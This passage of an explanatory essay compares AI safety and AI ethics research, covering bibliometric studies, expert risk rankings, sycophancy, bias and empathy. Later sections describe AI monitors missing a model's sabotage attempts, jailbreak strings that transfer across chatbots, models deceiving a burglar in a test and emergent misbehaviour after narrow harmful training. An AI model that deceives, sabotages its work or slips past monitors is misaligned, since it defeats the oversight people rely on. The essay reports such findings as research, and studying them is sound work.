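The dispute became more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, some researchers replied that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing. Commentators began to describe a split between AI safety and AI ethics.

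The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, rejected the word "schism." In a post excerpted by OODA Loop, Bender argued that the word implies a whole that has broken apart, and that no such whole ever existed. If Bender is right, people who call for the fields to reunite are mistaken about their history, though the fields could still have reasons to cooperate now.

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation. They collected 102,329 papers that appeared at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. If a paper matched S safety terms and E ethics terms, its score was:

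score = S / (S + E)

Roytburg and Miller classed papers that scored 1 as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. They counted 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They then combined each author's paper scores to classify the author, and linked people who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one camp.

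This figure probably overstates how much people avoid the other camp, because authors' labels depend partly on the papers they share with co-authors. Two people who have only written papers with each other automatically get the same label. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be linked, because a joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity. The result also depends heavily on how the calculation treats mixed authors, who made up 51 percent of the 4,564 people in the network.

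Another measure in *Mind the Gap* suggests a smaller gap. Within five links, 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. But according to the appendix, only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics were connected, and 23.6 percent within safety. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

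The keywords add more uncertainty. In a test on 225 papers labelled by the researchers, the safety terms wrongly picked out 41.3 percent of the papers they should have ignored, and the ethics terms 56 percent. The language model removed many of these errors, and its decisions matched one human reader's in 109 of 120 cases and another's in 113. But the keywords still determined how the papers were divided into camps. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a study of biased hiring that used either word could count as mixed. The ethics list includes "deepfakes" and "human-in-the-loop", which many safety researchers also write about.

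Different definitions also lead to different ways of dividing risks between safety and ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 on safety. Its list of risks puts sycophancy under safety but emotional overreliance under ethics, although the same chatbot may flatter a user and make them dependent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields' abstracts grew more alike over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. They caution that writing tools may explain some of this by making researchers' prose more uniform.

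Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's study mentioned race in their abstracts, partly because Silva's instructions assigned most work on social bias to ethics. But in a separate check of the 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their label, only 3 described racial harm in terms of safety. Several of the others showed that safety measures had caused the harm. For example, filters and training meant to remove toxic language worked against speakers of African American English. A safety team that considered bias outside its field could miss this kind of fault in its own product.

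### Which failures count as harm

The next table applies three possible tests to cases from this and earlier sections. The tests are whether the output harms anyone, whether the harm is catastrophic, and whether it falls within safety science's traditional concerns.

| Case | Any harm | Catastrophic harm | Harm to health, property or the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics" translated as "insecticides" | Yes | No | Yes |
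| Less profitable savings advice for women | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| A chatbot that encourages suicide | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flattery that makes an apology less likely | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control over an advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| The same love story 201 times | Probably not | No | No |
| A plain, accurate reply to a request for a recipe | No | No | No |

The Tigrinya mistranslation shows that a failure of fairness can be a safety problem even in the traditional sense. Discriminatory savings advice also fits the argument from harm, though less simply. A woman who puts her money in a deposit is worse off than if the chatbot had treated her like a comparable man, though she may be better off than if she had received no advice. The first comparison is the relevant one when the complaint is discrimination.

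Some questions about fairness are not about harm. In the nursing case, some applicants would lose places whichever standard the college chose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and can be measured. Arguing about which standard to use belongs to ethics and politics, but once the college has chosen one, finding and correcting departures from it is safety work on the broad conception.

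Empathy is most clearly a safety issue when it becomes harmful flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants became less willing to repair their relationships after receiving sycophantic advice, a modest but real harm. Adding warmth to a reply usually improves the product without making it safer. Someone who asks for a recipe, for example, isn't harmed by a plain answer.

The line is harder to draw for a user in distress. A curt reply may leave a suicidal person no worse off than silence would, but much worse off than a competent listener would. Which comparison is fair depends partly on what the company has offered. If the company advertises a chatbot for emotional support, people may turn to it instead of a friend or a crisis line, and a cold reply then takes the place of better help. If every missed benefit counted as harm, every improvement to a chatbot would be safety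 work, and Tasioulas's complaint would be justified.

Unequal empathy complicates the question further. In the audit by Si and colleagues, models showed men less empathy than women. If the lower amount would have been acceptable for everyone, men didn't need more to avoid harm, but they may still have a fair complaint that the models gave women more for no good reason.

Diversity is the least likely of the three to belong to AI safety. One pleasant story about Sarah and Marcus doesn't harm the person who receives it, but a more original story would be better. Portrayal can do more damage. For example, the effect Alvero and colleagues found on ratings of real candidates could keep someone from getting a job. A one-sided answer about the voting age might mislead a voter, though a single answer probably has little effect.

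Some harms from sameness appear only when many people use the same system. Suppose ten employers in a town use the same model to choose whom to interview, and the model undervalues applicants who learned their trade outside school. Such an applicant could miss out on all ten interviews because of the same mistake, and no single employer would see the pattern. If each employer used a different model, the applicant might still get some of the interviews.

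## How high a priority these goals deserve

People can agree that a biased or flattering chatbot does harm and still disagree about how much effort to put into fixing it. A laboratory that assigns ten researchers to hiring bias cannot also assign them to the risk of biological weapons.

### What a priority claim needs

To compare two projects, a funder needs to know how likely each harm is, how many people it would affect, how badly it would affect them, and how much the extra work would reduce it. In the simplest version, these estimates multiply:

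harm prevented = probability × people affected × harm to each × share prevented

The last factor should count only what the project adds to what others would do anyway.

Suppose a foundation can pay for only one team. The team could fix hospital software that ranks emergency patients less accurately if they belong to an ethnic minority, or it could work on preventing a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI. The numbers below are invented.

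| | Hospital software | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm | 90% | 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Share the team would prevent | 50% | 1% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 90 | 100 |

The pandemic team would prevent slightly more expected deaths. If the chance of the pandemic is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, that team prevents only 50 expected deaths, and the foundation should fix the software. Fixing the software is also the better choice if the team would remove a thousandth of the pandemic risk instead of a hundredth. The foundation could check the software estimates against hospital records, but it could not check the pandemic estimates against any records.

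The catastrophe still counts in the calculation even when its probability is in doubt. If one trusted adviser puts the chance at 2 percent and an equally trusted one puts it at 0.1 percent, the average is still 1.05 percent. The foundation would need a reason to trust the second adviser much more before moving the pandemic far down its list.

A goal's priority also depends on what others are doing or will do about it. If a regulator is going to make the hospital fix half the problem anyway, the software team prevents 45 deaths instead of 90. If a hundred teams already work on pandemics, another one will probably add less than the first did. So spending the next million dollars on the worst problem doesn't always do the most good.

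The formula also leaves out ethical judgments on both sides, which better data would not settle. Some people think a hospital that gives patients worse care because of their ethnicity does them a wrong beyond the deaths that result. Others give human extinction extra weight because it would prevent all future generations from existing.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to rank AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025.

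For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

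| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Three of the 24 risks in the study are close to fairness and empathy: unfair discrimination (100 panel members had expertise in it), unequal performance across groups (89), and overreliance, which includes emotional dependence (111). None of the three ranked in the top five, so each had an average severity of 3.44 or less. Overreliance ranked 20th. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations.

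Overreliance ranked higher, at eighth, on a separate question that asked all the experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have noticed it more when thinking outside their own fields, or cared about effects that the severity scale doesn't measure. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent of the experts chose them, so the panel was far from agreeing on which risks matter most.

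MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has little on diversity and nothing directly on a lack of empathy. Its definitions put cultural homogenization under a broader risk, the devaluation of human work and creativity, and misrepresentation of groups under unfair discrimination. The ranking therefore doesn't show that varied stories or kind replies are a low priority.

### A broad definition of catastrophe

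The study defines "catastrophic" broadly, so a 5 percent chance that overreliance on chatbots will cause a catastrophe within five years is less extraordinary than it sounds. The definition covers any one of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, a global loss of privacy, or systemic oppression on a global scale. When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that helped run the study.

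Of these thresholds, a million deaths is much worse than a loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Treating the two as equivalent values each life at $100,000, while American regulators typically use more than $10 million. Ordinary losses can also add up to a "catastrophe" without any single disaster. One expert thought it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years.

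The average severity scores have the opposite problem of making very different risks look similar. Another expert gave unfair discrimination a 70 percent chance of "substantial" harm and a 30 percent chance of "severe" harm. This averages 3.3, close to the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, even though the expert saw no chance of a catastrophe.

Each step up the scale covers far more damage than the last. A risk that is certain to cost $100 million scores 3. A risk with an even chance of costing nothing or $100 billion also scores 3 on average, but its expected cost is 500 times as high. Similar scores are therefore poor evidence that two risks deserve similar effort.

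Experts also disagreed about what to compare AI with. One described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Perhaps dozens or hundreds of them die each year as a result. The expert asked whether all those deaths should count as harm from the formula if the patients' insurance would not pay for a better test.

### Who was on the panel

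The experts worked in 37 countries, but 79 percent of those whose region is known were in North America or Europe. About 45 percent worked at universities and 4 percent at leading AI companies, and 68 percent were men. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part in the survey. Saeri and colleagues could trace 826 invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys, and other experts put themselves forward. Each expert estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Someone who has spent years studying a danger may overestimate it, though this could raise the scores for discrimination as easily as those for weapons.

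Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. But the tournaments defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths instead of the panel's one million, so their figures do not directly contradict the panel's.

The largest gap for setting priorities is that Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts which remedies work or what they cost. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by almost 10 percentage points between the two scenarios. This could mean that experts think those dangers are easier to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues point out that high estimates also have more room to fall. They cite an international standard under which organizations should divide their effort in proportion to expected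 harm. An organization that followed this rule could spend most of its money on a severe problem that nobody knows how to reduce.

The right priority also depends on who is setting it. A hospital can do little about the race between AI developers, but it can test its own software on different groups of patients. The experts considered users and the public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models.

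It is harder to tell how much work others already do on fairness. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* asserts that governments treat fairness as far less urgent than cybersecurity and misuse. If so, a little extra work on fairness might achieve a lot. But discrimination law protected applicants and borrowers long before AI, and courts and agencies can apply it to new software. Finding violations may be more neglected, since a rejected applicant rarely knows how a model treated other applicants.

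### Whether one danger distracts from another

Some critics say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophes caused by AI, AI's present effects on society, or its benefits. They then asked how worried the participants were about various risks.

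Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. This is good evidence that public concern about one risk can grow without reducing concern about another. In every experiment, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

The survey is weaker evidence about money, staff and laws, because an agency with fifty testers has to choose what they test, even though people can worry about two things at once. Reading a few headlines in a survey may also affect people differently from years of news coverage.

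In *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), policy researcher Erich Grunewald examined real-world evidence, including new policies, web searches, the online following of AI ethics researchers, and donations to groups that work on present harms. Grunewald found little sign that the growing attention to extinction had hurt any of these. However, the release of ChatGPT increased interest in AI of every kind at about the same time, which could have hidden a modest distraction.

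Individual institutions sometimes drop one subject to focus on another. Britain's AI institute stopped working on bias in 2025 while continuing its work on severe risks, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* left bias out to concentrate on newer dangers. But the British government mainly cited security and crime as reasons for its decision, so fear of extinction was at most part of the cause.

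The reverse complaint is that work on bias takes resources from preventing catastrophe. Silva found very few safety papers that were mainly about catastrophic risks, but most of the other papers could help with either kind of harm. A shortage of research on catastrophe also does not show that research on bias caused it.

### Homogenization as a shared weakness

The case for a higher priority would be stronger if these properties also reduced larger risks. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity does. Models learn from records that already leave out many minorities, then repeat the most common patterns even more often. Rios-Sialer argues that rare cases matter because new ideas often start at the margins and unusual events reveal security flaws and cause accidents. If people rely on models that leave such cases out, they may gradually lose the ability to imagine alternatives, and with it their influence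 over their own culture.

The first part of this argument is well supported. In Rios-Sialer's test, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes made the nurse a woman even when the story began with "nurse and his partner". The later steps are mostly conjecture. No experiment has followed a society that relied on uniform AI for decades, and people who hear the same story from a chatbot can still read novels and talk to their neighbours.

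Rios-Sialer also compares chatbots with social networks, whose recommendations narrowed what people saw and, in some countries, contributed to mass violence. The comparison is only partly apt, because a feed that gives each group its own version of events makes the group's members more alike but increases the differences between groups. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer might instead leave them with more in common. In the Delphi study, 21.6 percent of experts chose the loss of a shared reality as a top concern, which the study attributes to personalized misinformation.

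A better-supported danger is that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same ones more often than chance. But the overlap was greater among larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

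Diversity affects safety directly because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Suppose a monitor misses 100 of 1,000 attempts by a model to sabotage its work. If a second monitor also misses a tenth of all attempts, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, about 10 attempts will get past both. If it misses 60 of the same 100, 60 will get through, and if it misses all 100, the second monitor adds nothing.

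*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities improved. Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that models share. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that bypassed safety training, and many of the same strings worked on commercial chatbots that the researchers could not inspect.

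These results support giving diversity some priority on safety grounds, but only diversity in the mistakes that monitors make. A model that writes a hundred different nurse stories may still have the same blind spots. To reduce shared failures, a developer would need monitors that learned from different data or use different methods, for example, and would have to check that their mistakes actually differ. A simple program that blocks certain actions could be a more useful second check than another large language model.

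Rios-Sialer suggests a further link to severe risks. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Rios-Sialer hypothesises that a little malice activates broader patterns of harm that the model learned from human text, and that these patterns make its behaviour converge in the same way a common story does. Showing that the two effects share a cause would require an experiment that changed one and measured the other.

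### Whether a caring AI would be a safer one

The argument for empathy is that an AI that cared about people would not want to harm them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, made a version of this argument at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects AI to become more intelligent than people and doubts that people could keep it submissive. The only example he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he argued that developers should try to give AI something like "maternal instincts". He admitted that he did not know how to do this.

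If the plan worked, it would be enormously valuable, because the AI would protect people even when nobody could supervise it. But real mothers are an imperfect model, because they often put their own children ahead of other people's, and they overrule a child for its own good. An AI that treated adults like babies could keep them safe while taking away their freedom. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

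A more concrete proposal draws on brain research, which has found that some of the same activity occurs when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu and colleagues tried to create a similar overlap in language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they were about the model or someone else, and recorded the model's internal activity for each. Training then reduced the average squared difference between the two:

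loss = average of (activity for self − activity for other)²

The researchers tested the models on a scenario in which a burglar asks which room contains a valuable object. A small Mistral model answered deceptively 73.6 percent of the time before training and 17.2 percent afterwards. For two larger models, the rate fell from 100 percent to 9.3 and 2.7 percent, with little loss of general ability.

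The training did change the model's behaviour, but it isn't clear that the change has much to do with caring. A kind person might well lie to a burglar to protect the owner. The training may simply have made it harder for the model to distinguish its own information from the burglar's, which it must do to deceive. That could be useful, since deception is one of the main dangers of advanced AI. It could also cause trouble, because a doctor or teacher has to remember that other people know and want different things. The test scenarios were also short and simple, and a capable model with a goal of its own might find other ways to mislead.

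None of this research supports making chatbots sound more sympathetic as a way to prevent catastrophe. A model can learn which words readers find caring without acquiring any motive to help them, and training it only to sound warm can make it less accurate. If a model had harmful goals, sounding convincingly sympathetic would make it better at manipulating people. Measures of expressed and perceived empathy could mislead developers, because a model that only imitated caring would get a high score, as would one that cared. To test for a motive to help, researchers would have to see what a model does when helping someone conflicts with earning a high score, ideally when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

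### Whether better models fix bias by themselves

If ordinary progress made models fair, there would be little need for separate work on fairness. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether more capable models also do better on safety tests. It combined the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for each model's general ability, then checked how closely the ranking of models by ability matched their ranking on various safety tests. A close match would suggest that a problem shrinks as models improve, whether or not anyone works on it.

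Scores on several tests of truthfulness and alignment correlated closely with general ability, but scores on tests of bias did not. This suggests that developers could not rely on bigger models to solve the problem of bias. However, the models tested are now old, and a weak correlation can also mean that a test is noisy or that companies trained for it to different degrees.

Later results do not show steady improvement. Leading models have nearly solved BBQ, but bias in the hiring audits often changed direction instead of disappearing, and newer image generators were not consistently fairer than older ones.

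Progress should help more with errors caused by a lack of skill, such as mistakes in transcribing an accent or translating from Tigrinya. Suppose a transcription program gets 2 percent of words wrong for one group and 10 percent for another. If a better model halves both rates, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 4, though the second group's error rate is still five times the first's. Progress may not reduce unequal treatment, because a more capable model might be better at guessing a user's gender or class from a few sentences.

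Much more capable models are also still sycophantic, but in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, balanced instructions reduced sycophancy by about half or more. Few proposals for preventing a catastrophe have produced a measured reduction of that size with so little effort. A company with severe risks to manage can therefore have good reason to fix sycophancy first, because doing so would take very little away from its other work.
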